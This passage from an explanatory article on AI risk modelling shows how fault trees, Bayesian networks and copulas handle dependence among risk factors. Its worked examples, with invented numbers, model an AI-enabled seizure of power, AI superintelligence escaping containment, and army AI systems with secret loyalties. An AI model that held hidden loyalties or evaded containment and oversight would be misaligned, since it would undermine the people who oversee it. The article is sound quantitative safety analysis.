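He tested how far the result depended on his inputs. Using low estimates for every premise gave about 1%, and using high ones gave about 40%. The results varied less when he drew the inputs at random from ranges, but he cautioned that this missed some of the correlations. Someone who is too optimistic about one premise may well be too optimistic about the others, so drawing each input separately lets the errors cancel out too often.

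*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presented a fault tree for a similar outcome five years before Carlsmith. The top event is a catastrophe caused by AI far more intelligent than humans, and it happens only if six conditions all hold. Such AI must be possible, someone must build the "seed" AI that improves itself until it reaches that level, and attempts to contain it must fail. Human attempts to give it safe goals must fail, it must not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

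Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They were also unsure of some of the tree's logic. The tree lists four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI, and they marked the gate joining them "AND/OR?" because it was unclear whether one would be enough or all four were necessary.

The choice of gate can matter more than the dependence does. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each of the four measures has a 20% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, it fails when any one does. Under independence, the probabilities of failure are 0.16% and 59%, as before. With the dependence from the table above, they become 2.6% and 47%, which are closer together but still far apart. Barrett and Baum suggested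 assigning a probability to each version of the gate, which at least includes the uncertainty about the gate in the calculation.

Barrett and Baum also discuss an example of dependence that AND gates don't show. If developers create the seed AI early, it may improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but they have less time to learn how to give it safe goals. An early date therefore makes one of the six conditions less likely and another more likely. Multiplying the conditions' marginal probabilities would ignore this dependence. Barrett and Baum added arrows to parts of the tree to show how policies could influence several events, which makes it more like a Bayesian network.

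### Scenarios without probabilities

Many scenario projects branch like trees but attach no probabilities to the branches. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a detailed example that covers developments up to April 2025. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. In "Plateau", a company bets on an enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors retreat and society adapts to modest AI. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model openly, and a wave of automated cyberattacks follows. In one ending of "Big AI", a handful of firms are too powerful for governments to challenge.

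The scenarios include numbers for computing power and the automation of AI research, but not for how likely each scenario is. The Centre for Future Generations explains in its account of the method that the team considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also leaves likelihood out of its scope. Omitting likelihoods is reasonable for testing whether a policy would work in very different futures, but it means that neither set of scenarios can show how likely power concentration is.

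Adding probabilities afterwards would be difficult because the ten endings leave out some quite possible futures, so their probabilities would not sum to 100%. The think tank's team began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can triple the speed of AI research and whether one developer is at least a year ahead, which gave 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded some combinations as implausible, including a US-China AI arms race without automated AI research. It discarded others as less useful to policymakers, including futures in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, though it did not consider these unlikely.

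The team also chose questions that affect one another as little as possible, leaving out "upstream" events that mainly act through the nine questions. This avoids repetition, but it does not make the answers independent. For example, the team left out a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of AI chips. The team says this would hold back the growth of computing power, making automated AI research less likely, and would also make an arms race more likely. The answers to those two questions would then be dependent even if neither affected the other, and their shared cause would not be among the nine questions.

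## Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows connect variables without forming loops, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. In the scenario tree above, the common cause is fast AI progress, and all 15 probabilities follow from three invented numbers: the chance of fast progress, the chance of each factor if progress is fast, and the chance of each factor if it is not.

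### Nodes, arrows and probability tables

Each node in the graph is a variable. An arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second. A node's table lists its probability for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has only a marginal probability. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized these networks. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, illustrates them with a wet pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. No arrow runs from the season to slipperiness, because the season matters only through the wetness. The probability of any combination of these five variables is the product of one entry from each table:

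P(season) × P(rain|season) × P(sprinkler|season) × P(wet|rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery|wet).

For any network with variables X₁ to Xₙ, the factorization formula is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁|parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ|parents of Xₙ).

*9.3 Belief Networks*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that a Bayesian network uses the chain rule with fewer conditions. In a scenario tree, each probability depends on everything earlier on the path, but in a network it depends only on the variable's parents. This assumes that the other earlier variables make no difference once we know the parents' values, and the missing arrows represent that assumption. A network in which every variable points to all the later ones assumes no independence and needs as many probabilities as a complete tree.

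Engineers and doctors have used Bayesian networks for decades to diagnose faults and diseases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the tools for capturing links between events in AI risk.

### Fast AI progress as a common cause

Let F stand for fast AI progress in the four-factor example. "Fast" might mean that by the end of 2028, at least one company's AI does practically all of that company's research. Suppose F has a probability of 20%, and each of the four factors has a 60% chance of occurring if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow (not fast). These numbers are invented.

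One arrow runs from F to each factor, and none run between the factors, so the factorization is

P(F, A, B, C, D) = P(F) × P(A|F) × P(B|F) × P(C|F) × P(D|F).

The factors are independent once we know the speed of progress. If progress is fast, learning that one company has a large lead does not change the 60% chance that oversight fails. But a forecaster who does not know the speed should treat the factors as dependent, since each one that occurs is evidence of fast progress.

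Each factor still has a marginal probability of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. The probability that all four occur is

0.2 × 0.6⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.02592 + 0.00008 = 0.026, or 2.6%.

Nearly all of that comes from the first term. If all four factors occur, progress is almost certainly fast.

| Number of factors that occur | Independent factors | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 53.0% |
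| One | 41.0% | 26.4% |
| Two | 15.4% | 10.8% |
| Three | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| All four | 0.16% | 2.6% |

As in the scenario tree, the probability of at least three factors is 9.8% and that of at least one is 47%, because the network generates the tree's branch probabilities. At each branch, the chance of the next factor is 60% times the probability of fast progress given the path so far, plus 10% times the probability of slow progress. After A has occurred, for instance, fast progress has a probability of 0.12/0.20, or 60%, and B has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. For D, the last factor in the tree, the calculation gives:

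| How many of A, B and C occurred | Chance of fast progress | Chance of D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| One | 22.9% | 21.4% |
| Two | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Three | 98.2% | 59.1% |

The right-hand column matches the tree's probabilities for D. These level off just below 60% because fast progress is already nearly certain once three factors have occurred.

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) describes adding variables in this way as a general approach. Analysts introduce auxiliary variables whose uncertainty is easier to judge, and the dependence among the original variables arises from them. Here, a forecaster need only estimate how likely an attempt to seize power is in a fast world and in a slow one, rather than how likely it is given a large lead, loyal AI and failed oversight.

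### How strong the common cause is

The 60% and 10% determine how strongly the factors are correlated through their common cause. The table below varies them while keeping the marginal probabilities of fast progress and of each factor at 20%.

| Chance of each factor if fast / if slow | Correlation of each pair | All four | At least three | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 0 | 0.16% | 2.7% | 59% |
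| 40% / 15% | 0.06 | 0.55% | 4.5% | 56% |
| 60% / 10% | 0.25 | 2.6% | 9.8% | 47% |
| 80% / 5% | 0.56 | 8.2% | 16.4% | 35% |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The probability that all four factors occur rises 125-fold from the first row to the last. A correlation of 0.06, which an analyst might well dismiss as negligible, more than triples this probability.

The correlation in each row is the squared difference between the two conditional probabilities. For the middle row, it is (0.60 − 0.10)² = 0.25. This shortcut works because fast progress has the same marginal probability as the factors. In general, the correlation is the squared difference multiplied by P(F)(1 − P(F)) and divided by p(1 − p), where p is the marginal probability of each factor.

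The same correlation can come from a rarer and stronger cause. Suppose fast progress has a probability of only 10%, and each factor has an 80% chance of occurring if progress is fast and 13.3% if it is slow. Each factor still has a probability of 20% and each pair still has a joint probability of 8%, but the chance of all four rises from 2.6% to 4.1%. If fast progress instead has a probability of 50%, with conditional probabilities of 40% and 0%, the chance of all four is 1.3%. The correlations alone therefore don't determine the joint risk, even if there is one common cause with two possible values. A Gaussian copula, described in the next section, rests on a different assumption about the same correlation.

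Some of the inputs need much more care than others. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, works out how far errors spread through a network of about 30 variables, which he built with a plant pathologist to diagnose root disorders in apple trees. When a cause x affects an outcome y, an error in the probability of x changes the probability of y by that error times

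P(y|x) − P(y|not x).

This difference can't exceed 1, so an error in a cause's probability never causes a larger error in the effect's probability. In the four-factor example, all four factors have a 12.96% chance of occurring if progress is fast and 0.01% if it is slow. Raising the probability of fast progress by ten points, from 20% to 30%, raises the chance of all four by only 1.3 points, to 3.9%.

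For a rare outcome, though, the relative error matters more, and it can be large. If each factor's chance in a fast world is 70% instead of 60%, with the other inputs unchanged, the chance of all four nearly doubles to 4.8%, because the 70% enters the product four times. Doubling each factor's chance in a slow world from 10% to 20% raises the result only to 2.7%. Forecasters interested in the worst case should therefore spend most of their time estimating the factors' chances in a fast world.

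### Updating on evidence

In a network, evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others, including the variables whose arrows point to it. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The odds of fast progress start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Since each factor is six times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, observing one multiplies the odds by six.

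One factor therefore raises the odds of fast progress to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A second raises them to 36 to 4, or 90%, and a third to 216 to 4, or 98%. Learning that a factor has not occurred is weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, which lowers the probability from 20% to 10%.

The first factor to occur raises the chance that all four occur from 2.6% to 13%. Under independence, it would raise that chance from 0.16% to 0.8%. An analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the danger in advance and raise the estimate too little once the first factor occurred.

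Learning the speed of progress directly changes the joint risk even more than a warning does, because it can also lower the risk. The chance of all four factors becomes 13% if progress is fast and 0.01% if it is slow, a ratio of about 1,300. A government that can postpone an expensive safeguard might therefore gain a lot from measuring the speed first, provided it can still install the safeguard in time.

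Experts can also use networks to correct their intuitions. Henrion's pathologist wrote eight typical orchard cases to test the finished network, and in some of them he estimated the value of a fungicide to be far higher than the network calculated. After going through the reasoning in detail, he accepted the calculated values.

When two pieces of evidence conflict, the updated probability can be sensitive to a single conditional probability. In the same orchard network, a warm autumn followed by cold spells without snow put the probability of cold damage in the region at 95%. The expert also put the chance of hearing no reports of damage at 2.5% if damage had occurred and 95% if it had not. If no reports arrived, the probability of damage dropped to 33%. Had the expert said 10% instead of 2.5%, it would have dropped only to 67%. Similarly, if a forecaster expects fast AI progress but sees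 none of the usual signs, the updated probability of fast progress will depend heavily on how often those signs fail to appear when progress is fast.

### Observing and intervening

If fast progress is the common cause of a large AI lead and loyal AI in key posts, preventing the lead leaves the probability of loyal AI in key posts at 20%. Learning, without intervening, that nobody gained a large lead lowers that probability to 15%, because fast progress then becomes less likely.

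Pearl represents an intervention by deleting the arrows that point to the variable, fixing its value and leaving the other tables unchanged. In his garden, a neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained. A gardener who turns the sprinkler on can infer nothing about the rain. The notation "do" marks the difference:

P(B|not A) = 15%, but P(B|do(not A)) = 20%.

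The gap is widest when two events always follow their common cause, as in the last row of the sensitivity table. Observing A then makes B certain, while forcing A to occur leaves B's probability at 20%. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that observing and intervening give different answers in this case.

Confusing the two can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a takeover needs at least three of the four factors, which gives a 9.8% risk. Without a large lead, it needs all three of the others. An analyst who looks only at the branches of the tree without a large lead finds a 2.3% chance of that. But those branches mostly represent slow worlds, and a ban on large leads would also apply in fast ones. The correct risk under the ban is 0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or 4.4%, which is less than half the original risk but almost twice what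 the analyst would report.

An intervention can even have the opposite effect to what the correlation suggests. *11.1 Probabilistic Causal Models*, a later section of the same textbook, gives the example of marijuana and hard drugs. A predisposition to take drugs could make people more likely to use both, even if the side effects of marijuana put some users off hard drugs. Marijuana users could then be more likely to take hard drugs, although giving someone marijuana would lower the chance that they do. A large AI lead and failed oversight could be related in a similar way. Fast progress might make both more likely, while the lead itself alarms legislators into tightening supervision.

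Data on which events coincide can't settle such questions alone. Suppose that fast progress produces a large lead, and the lead produces loyal AI. Observations fit this chain exactly as well as they fit a network in which the lead causes both fast progress and loyal AI. *11.1 Probabilistic Causal Models* concludes more generally that observation alone can't distinguish a chain from a common cause. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) warns that a factorization that fits the data may stop being valid once somebody controls one of the variables. Anyone who uses a network to compare policies therefore has to justify the direction of each arrow with knowledge of how the causes work.

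### Policies that work only in some worlds

Most policies make a factor less likely without ruling it out. Pearl's method covers these policies too, because an analyst can replace a variable's probability table instead of fixing its value. For example, a team of inspectors might halve the chance of loyal AI in key posts when new AI systems arrive yearly, but fail to keep up when they arrive weekly. Another programme might do nothing until progress becomes fast, then halve that same chance by suspending the army's purchases of AI.

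| Policy | Probability of loyal AI | All four factors | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Halve the chance only in slow worlds | 16% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Halve the chance only in fast worlds | 14% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

The first policy lowers the marginal probability of loyal AI by four percentage points, and the second lowers it by six. But the first lowers the probability that all four factors occur together by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while the second halves it. An official who compared only the effects on the marginal probability would see a modest difference between the policies.

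Slowing AI progress would make all four factors less likely. If a policy halved the probability of fast progress from 20% to 10%, the chance of all four would fall to 1.3%, the same as from halving the probability of loyal AI in fast worlds. The example can't show which would be easier to achieve. It also assumes that the policy has no other effects, such as moving AI development to a country with weaker oversight.

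### Large tables and noisy-OR gates

The common-cause network needs nine probabilities, one for fast progress and two for each factor, while the complete tree needs 15. With ten factors, the network needs 21 and the tree needs 1,023. The network needs fewer because each factor has only one parent. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so one with ten parents would need 1,024 by itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists this exponential growth among the main limits of Bayesian networks for AI risk.

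Analysts can sometimes merge parent variables. In Henrion's orchard model, water stress and winter stress had the same effects on the roots, so he replaced them with a single variable for either kind of stress. This cut the number of judgments for each affected variable to a third.

Another way is to assume a simple rule for how causes combine. A noisy-OR gate assumes that each of several causes can produce the effect on its own, with its own probability and independently of the others. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Because no list of causes is complete, analysts usually add a leak term, the probability that the effect occurs when all the listed causes are absent. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) describes the leak as an additional cause that stands for everything missing from the model.

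Suppose, in a variant of the four-factor example, that a large lead, loyal AI and failed oversight can each prompt an attempt to seize power. The leak is 5%, for attempts with other origins. A large lead produces an attempt with a probability of 10%, loyal AI with 30% and failed oversight with 20%. If all three are present, the probability of an attempt is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80) = 1 − 0.479 = 0.52, or 52%.

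Omitting the factor for each absent cause gives the probabilities for the other combinations. If only a large lead and loyal AI are present, for example, the probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 40%. Four judgments are enough to fill the table's eight entries, and with ten causes, eleven judgments would fill 1,024.

Analysts must remove the leak from a forecaster's estimate for each cause before combining the estimates. If loyal AI is the only listed cause present, a forecaster should put the chance of an attempt at 33.5%, which is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 and includes the leak. Henrion's correction divides the chance of no attempt by the chance that the leak produces none: 0.665/0.95 = 0.70. If analysts skipped this correction for all three causes, they would count the leak four times and get 59% instead of 52%.

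For the apple trees, the noisy-OR rule worked well. The pathologist had put the probability that a tree would keep growing late in the season at 10% normally, 60% after a warm autumn, 80% after late pruning and 90% after both. The rule predicts 91% for both from the first three numbers. For one symptom with several levels of severity, the rule reduced the number of judgments needed from 54 to 10, and the results were again close to the pathologist's estimates.

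A noisy-OR gate may be less suited to coups, because it can't represent causes that are weak alone but strong together. For example, a leader with loyal AI might never dare to act while the courts still work, but be quite likely to act once they fail. The gate also can't represent a cause that makes the effect less likely. An alternative is logistic regression, where each cause that is present multiplies the odds of the effect by a fixed amount. With the same leak and the same probabilities for each cause alone, logistic regression gives a 91% chance of an attempt when all three causes are present, compared with 52% for the noisy-OR gate.

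*9.3 Belief Networks* contains a similar comparison with four causes. The effect has a 1% probability with none of them present and between 5% and 20% with only one. With all four, its probability is 44% under the noisy-OR rule and 99.7% under logistic regression. Both rules fit every single-cause judgment exactly, so those judgments give no reason to prefer either. An analyst estimating a tail probability should ask at least one more question, about the case where all the causes are present.

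### Explaining away

A common cause makes its effects dependent even when nobody has observed anything. Two independent causes with a common effect become dependent only after someone learns about the effect. Finding one cause then makes the other less likely, which statisticians call explaining away.

The fire alarm example in *9.3 Belief Networks* shows how much new evidence can change a probability. Either a fire or tampering can set off the alarm. The probability of tampering is initially 2%, and a report that people are leaving the building raises it to 40%. If there is also smoke, fire becomes the likely explanation and the probability of tampering falls to 3%.

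An investigation of secret loyalties could go the same way. Suppose that 10% of an army's AI systems have a secret loyalty and 10% have an ordinary software fault, independently of each other. Either makes the system refuse a certain lawful order, and nothing else does. A refusal then raises the probability of a secret loyalty from 10% to 0.10/0.19, or 53%. If engineers find a fault, the probability returns to 10%, so engineers who stopped looking at that point would miss a secret loyalty in one in ten such cases.

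This can mislead anyone who estimates dependence from records of incidents. In a file of refusals, every system without a fault has a secret loyalty, but only 10% of those with a fault do. The file therefore shows a strong negative dependence between loyalties and faults, although the two are independent in the army as a whole. Analysts could make the same mistake if they used only records of coup attempts to judge whether the causes of coups tend to occur together. They would also need comparable information about times and places without an attempt.

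### Omitted common causes

Every missing arrow is an assumption of independence, which can be false if the analyst overlooks a shared cause. *9.3 Belief Networks* illustrates this with light bulbs. An analyst might model each bulb as breaking independently, but if several came from the same bad batch, one breaking raises the probability that the others will too. An analyst who thinks of the batch can fix this by adding it as a parent of those bulbs.

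In the four-factor example, the factors are independent given the speed of AI progress. Now suppose there is an even chance of an international crisis whenever progress is fast. Each factor then has a 90% chance of occurring with a crisis and 30% without one, while a crisis makes no difference in slow worlds. The average in fast worlds is still 60%, so every probability in the original network remains correct. But the chance of all four factors is

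0.2 × (0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴) + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.067, or 6.7%.

The original network gives 2.6%. Checking its tables one by one would not reveal the error, because the error is a missing arrow.

A forecaster can detect the omission by estimating whether loyal AI still has a 60% chance if progress is fast and someone has gained a large lead. With the hidden crisis, the chance would be 75%, because the lead is evidence of a crisis. Any estimate other than 60% means the factors are still dependent after accounting for speed, so the network needs another common cause or an arrow between the factors.

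Henrion regards a failure of independence as a useful clue to a hidden variable. In one case, his expert first said that records of cold weather explained both the cold damage in one orchard and the reports of cold damage in the region. On reflection, the expert decided that the damage and the reports were still linked after allowing for the weather. Discussion revealed an unstated intermediate variable, whether cold damage had in fact occurred across the region. Once this was added, the expert was content to treat the orchard's damage and the reports as independent.

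Omitted causes also affect predictions about policy. Pearl points out that when nobody has measured one of a variable's parents, data may not be enough to predict the effect of changing the variable. But an investigator who doesn't know the season could still work out how turning on the sprinkler affects the pavement by comparing days with the same rainfall, because rain is the only other route from the season to the wet pavement. No such records exist for AI-enabled coups, so an analyst can only list the plausible common causes and test how much each would change the result.

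### Feedback loops

Bayesian networks can't contain loops, but some risk factors plausibly reinforce each other. An actor with a large AI lead can build AI that is loyal to it, which can then help extend the lead. Drawing an arrow in each direction would make the factorization formula invalid, since calculating each variable's probability would first require the other's value.

The usual way to avoid a loop is to give each variable a date. *11.1 Probabilistic Causal Models* gives the example that poverty in one year can cause sickness in the next, and sickness can cause poverty later. *8.5 Sequential Probability Models*, from an earlier edition of the textbook, calls a network that repeats the same variables at each time step a dynamic belief network. Such a network can include an arrow from a large lead in 2027 to loyal AI in 2028 and another from loyal AI in 2027 to a large lead in 2028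 without forming a loop.

Feedback can create strong dependence even without a common cause. Suppose that a large lead and loyal AI each have a 1.7% chance of first occurring in any year, and that this chance rises to 10% a year once the other has occurred in an earlier year. Each then has a 20% chance of occurring from 2027 through 2036. The chance that both occur in that period is 11%, compared with 4% if they were independent.

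A static network, which has no dates, can reproduce the 11% joint probability with a single arrow from the lead to loyal AI, but it would wrongly imply that preventing loyal AI has no effect on the lead. In the dated network, preventing loyal AI lowers the probability of a large lead from 20% to 16%, because loyal AI would have contributed to it. A static network may therefore be adequate for estimating a joint probability but not for choosing which factor to prevent.

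The dates make the tables larger. If each of the four factors can depend on the other three in the previous year and on the speed of AI progress, each needs 16 probabilities for the years before it has occurred. The four factors together need 64, even if the same probabilities apply every year. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, such networks are feasible but add many parameters and much uncertainty. The workshop report's alternative is to keep the model static and update it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to do so.

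## Copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate marginal distributions into one joint distribution. It describes only the dependence between the variables, so an analyst can use one without drawing arrows or deciding what causes what. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), a review led by the research organisation SaferAI, contrasts Bayesian networks, which model causal relationships, with copulas, which model dependence "without assuming causality". Copulas also suit quantities that can take any value in a range, such as the number of months an AI lead lasts. To use the trees and networks above, an analyst would first have to divide such a quantity into categories.

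### Sklar's theorem

The mathematician Abe Sklar introduced copulas in 1959. His theorem concerns distribution functions, which give the probability that a quantity is at most some value. Let F₁(x₁) be the probability that the first quantity is at most x₁, and let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the probability that every quantity is at most its own value. For any joint distribution F, there is a copula C such that

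F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

We can always split a joint distribution into its marginal distributions and a function that links them, called a copula. Conversely, any copula combined with any marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution, as Ignatieva and Platen explain in *Dependency in the International Stock Market*.

Suppose a forecaster gives an invented 80% chance that the longest AI lead before 2037 lasts at most 12 months, and an invented 90% chance that AI runs at most 30% of state functions by then. If the two quantities are independent, the copula is C(u, v) = u × v. The chance that both stay within their limits is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which leaves a 2% chance that both exceed them. If a longer lead always goes with a larger share of state functions run by AI, the copula is the smaller of u and v. The chance that both stay within their limits is then 80%, and the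 chance that both exceed them is 10%, even though the forecaster's two marginal probabilities are unchanged.

This separation lets one person estimate the length of the lead, another estimate the use of AI in government, and a third choose the copula. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using the separation to compare a business process with and without AI. Its example is a supply chain that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. When robots replace the human pickers, the analyst changes the distribution for that stage and can keep the rest of the model.

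The final probabilities usually come from simulation. A computer draws a set of percentiles from the copula, uses the marginal distributions to convert each percentile into a number of months or a share of state functions, and checks whether the outcome of interest occurs. After many thousands of draws, the fraction in which it occurs approximates its probability.

### The Gaussian copula for yes-or-no events

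The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the normal distribution, or bell curve. To apply it to the four-factor example, we give each factor a hidden score from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The factor occurs if its score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.84 for all four factors, because a score has a 20% chance of exceeding that value.

If the scores are correlated, the factors are dependent. The simplest version gives every pair of scores the same correlation ρ by building each score from two parts:

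score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × E.

M is the same for all four factors, while each factor has its own E. All of these are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Once we know that M has some value m, the factors are independent, and each occurs with probability

p(m) = Φ((√ρ × m − 0.84) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ is the distribution function of the normal distribution. The chance that all four occur is p(m)⁴, averaged over the possible values of m:

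P(all four) = ∫ p(m)⁴ φ(m) dm.

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at m, and the integral runs over all values of m. This has the same structure as the common-cause network, except that the common cause varies continuously rather than being either fast or slow. With a hidden correlation of 0.44, each factor has a 13% chance of occurring when M is average, 40% when M is one standard deviation above average, and 74% when M is two standard deviations above.

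| Hidden correlation | Correlation of the factors | A given pair occurs | At least three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 2.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 0.85% |
| 0.44 | 0.25 | 8% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 11.3% | 13.2% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first and last rows follow a general rule in the textbook chapter *Copulas*. A Gaussian copula with no correlation is the independence copula, and as the correlations approach 1 it approaches perfect dependence. Between these extremes, the correlation of the hidden scores is higher than the correlation of the factors. An analyst who enters the factors' correlation as the hidden correlation will therefore underestimate the risk. Here, entering the factors' 0.25 would put the chance of all four at 1.1%, less than half the correct figure.

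When five factors each have a probability of 50% and the hidden correlation is 0.5, the integral has an exact answer, which is useful for checking a program that calculates it. The threshold is then 0, and M and E have equal weight, so a factor occurs whenever its E is greater than −M. All five occur if −M is smaller than all five values of E. Since −M and the five Es are six independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the smallest. The probability that all five factors occur is therefore 1/6, compared with 1/32 if the factors were independent.

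### Comparison with the common-cause network

A hidden correlation of 0.436 gives every pair of factors the 8% joint probability used in the earlier sections. With this correlation, the Gaussian copula and the common-cause network give nearly the same results for everything else.

| Number of factors that occur | Common-cause network | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 53.7% |
| One | 26.4% | 24.4% |
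| Two | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Three | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| All four | 2.6% | 2.6% |

This agreement is partly luck, because the last section's network with a rarer and stronger common cause had the same pairwise probabilities but a 4.1% chance of all four factors occurring together.

The agreement also disappears as the number of factors grows. Suppose there were ten factors instead of four, each with a 20% probability, and each pair still had an 8% chance of occurring together. The chance that all ten occur is 0.12% in the common-cause network and 0.50% under the Gaussian copula. In the network, conditions never get worse than fast progress, which gives each factor a 60% chance. Under the copula, M can be two or three standard deviations above average, which makes each factor very likely. Two models can therefore give similar probabilities for a moderately rare outcome but different probabilities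 for a much rarer one.

### Tail dependence

For quantities that vary continuously, the choice of copula matters most in the extremes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that the longest AI lead lasts more than four years and a 1% chance that AI runs more than 70% of state functions. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.01%. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.13%. Under a Student t copula with the same correlation and a common choice of degrees of freedom, it is about 0.29%.

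The coefficient of tail dependence measures this difference. The upper coefficient is the probability that one quantity exceeds a high percentile given that the other exceeds the same percentile, in the limit as the percentile approaches 100%. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives both coefficients in terms of the copula:

upper: λᵤ = limit of (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u) as u approaches 1

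lower: λₗ = limit of C(u, u) / u as u approaches 0.

The lower coefficient applies to very low values of both quantities, such as a future with hardly any AI lead and hardly any AI in government. A coefficient of 0 means that extremes of one quantity eventually give no information about extremes of the other, and a coefficient of 1 means they always occur together.

For a Gaussian copula, both coefficients are 0 unless the correlation is exactly 1. With a correlation of 0.5, if the lead is beyond its 99th percentile, there is a 13% chance that the use of AI in government is also beyond its 99th percentile. At the 99.9th percentile, the chance is 5%, and it keeps falling towards 0. Under the t copula, the chance is 29% at the 99th percentile and 26% at the 99.9th, and its limit is 25%. The two copulas would look similar in ordinary years, but their estimates would differ more and more for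 worse years.

The t copula behaves differently because it divides all the normal scores by a single random number. When that number is small, every score becomes large at once. A parameter ν, called the degrees of freedom, controls how much the number varies. The example above uses ν = 4. As ν grows, the number becomes nearly constant, and the t copula approaches the Gaussian copula.

With a low ν, extremes can coincide even if the quantities have no correlation. The course slides *Quantitative Risk Management* (Embrechts, Frey and colleagues, 2020) give the t copula's tail dependence as 0.08 for four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* concludes from such cases that there is no general relation between linear correlation and dependence in the extremes. A forecaster therefore cannot work out from a correlation alone how often the worst cases coincide.

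The effect grows with the number of quantities. Embrechts and colleagues model the daily losses of five stocks with two different copulas. In both models, each pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.5, and each stock has a 1% chance of a large loss on any given day. All five have a large loss on the same day about once in 51 years under a Gaussian copula, and about once in five years under a t copula with three degrees of freedom.

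The coefficients compare the two quantities only at equal percentiles, so they can miss extremes that cluster elsewhere, for instance where AI leads are beyond their 99.9th percentile and levels of AI in government are beyond their 98th. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, argue that the usual measures can underestimate tail dependence for this reason. They prove that the Gaussian copula is not affected, because its tail dependence is greatest at equal percentiles. Its coefficient of 0 is therefore not an artefact of comparing only equal percentiles.

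### Four families

The Gaussian and t copulas treat high and low values symmetrically. The Clayton and Gumbel copulas do not, which makes them useful when two quantities are linked more strongly at one end. For two quantities at percentiles u and v, written as fractions, the formulas are:

- Gaussian: C(u, v) = Φᵨ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))
- Student t: C(u, v) = tᵥ,ᵨ(tᵥ⁻¹(u), tᵥ⁻¹(v)), where the subscript v stands for the degrees of freedom
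- Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ > 0
- Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ ≥ 1

In the Gaussian formula, Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into a normal score, and Φᵨ is the joint distribution function of two normal scores with correlation ρ. The t formula has the same structure but uses the t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. In the Clayton and Gumbel copulas, a larger θ means stronger dependence.

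A fair comparison needs a measure of overall dependence that applies to all four. Ordinary correlation is a poor choice because it also depends on the marginal distributions. In an extreme example from Embrechts and colleagues, the correlation between two heavily skewed quantities can't exceed 0.014 even if one always rises with the other. Kendall's tau avoids this problem by using only ranks. For two futures drawn at random from the joint distribution, it is the chance that the one with the longer AI lead also has more AI in government, minus the chance that it has less.

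A Gaussian or t copula with a correlation of 0.5 has a Kendall's tau of 1/3. The Clayton copula reaches the same value with θ = 1, and the Gumbel copula with θ = 1.5.

| Copula | λₗ | λᵤ | Both below 1st percentile | Both above 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
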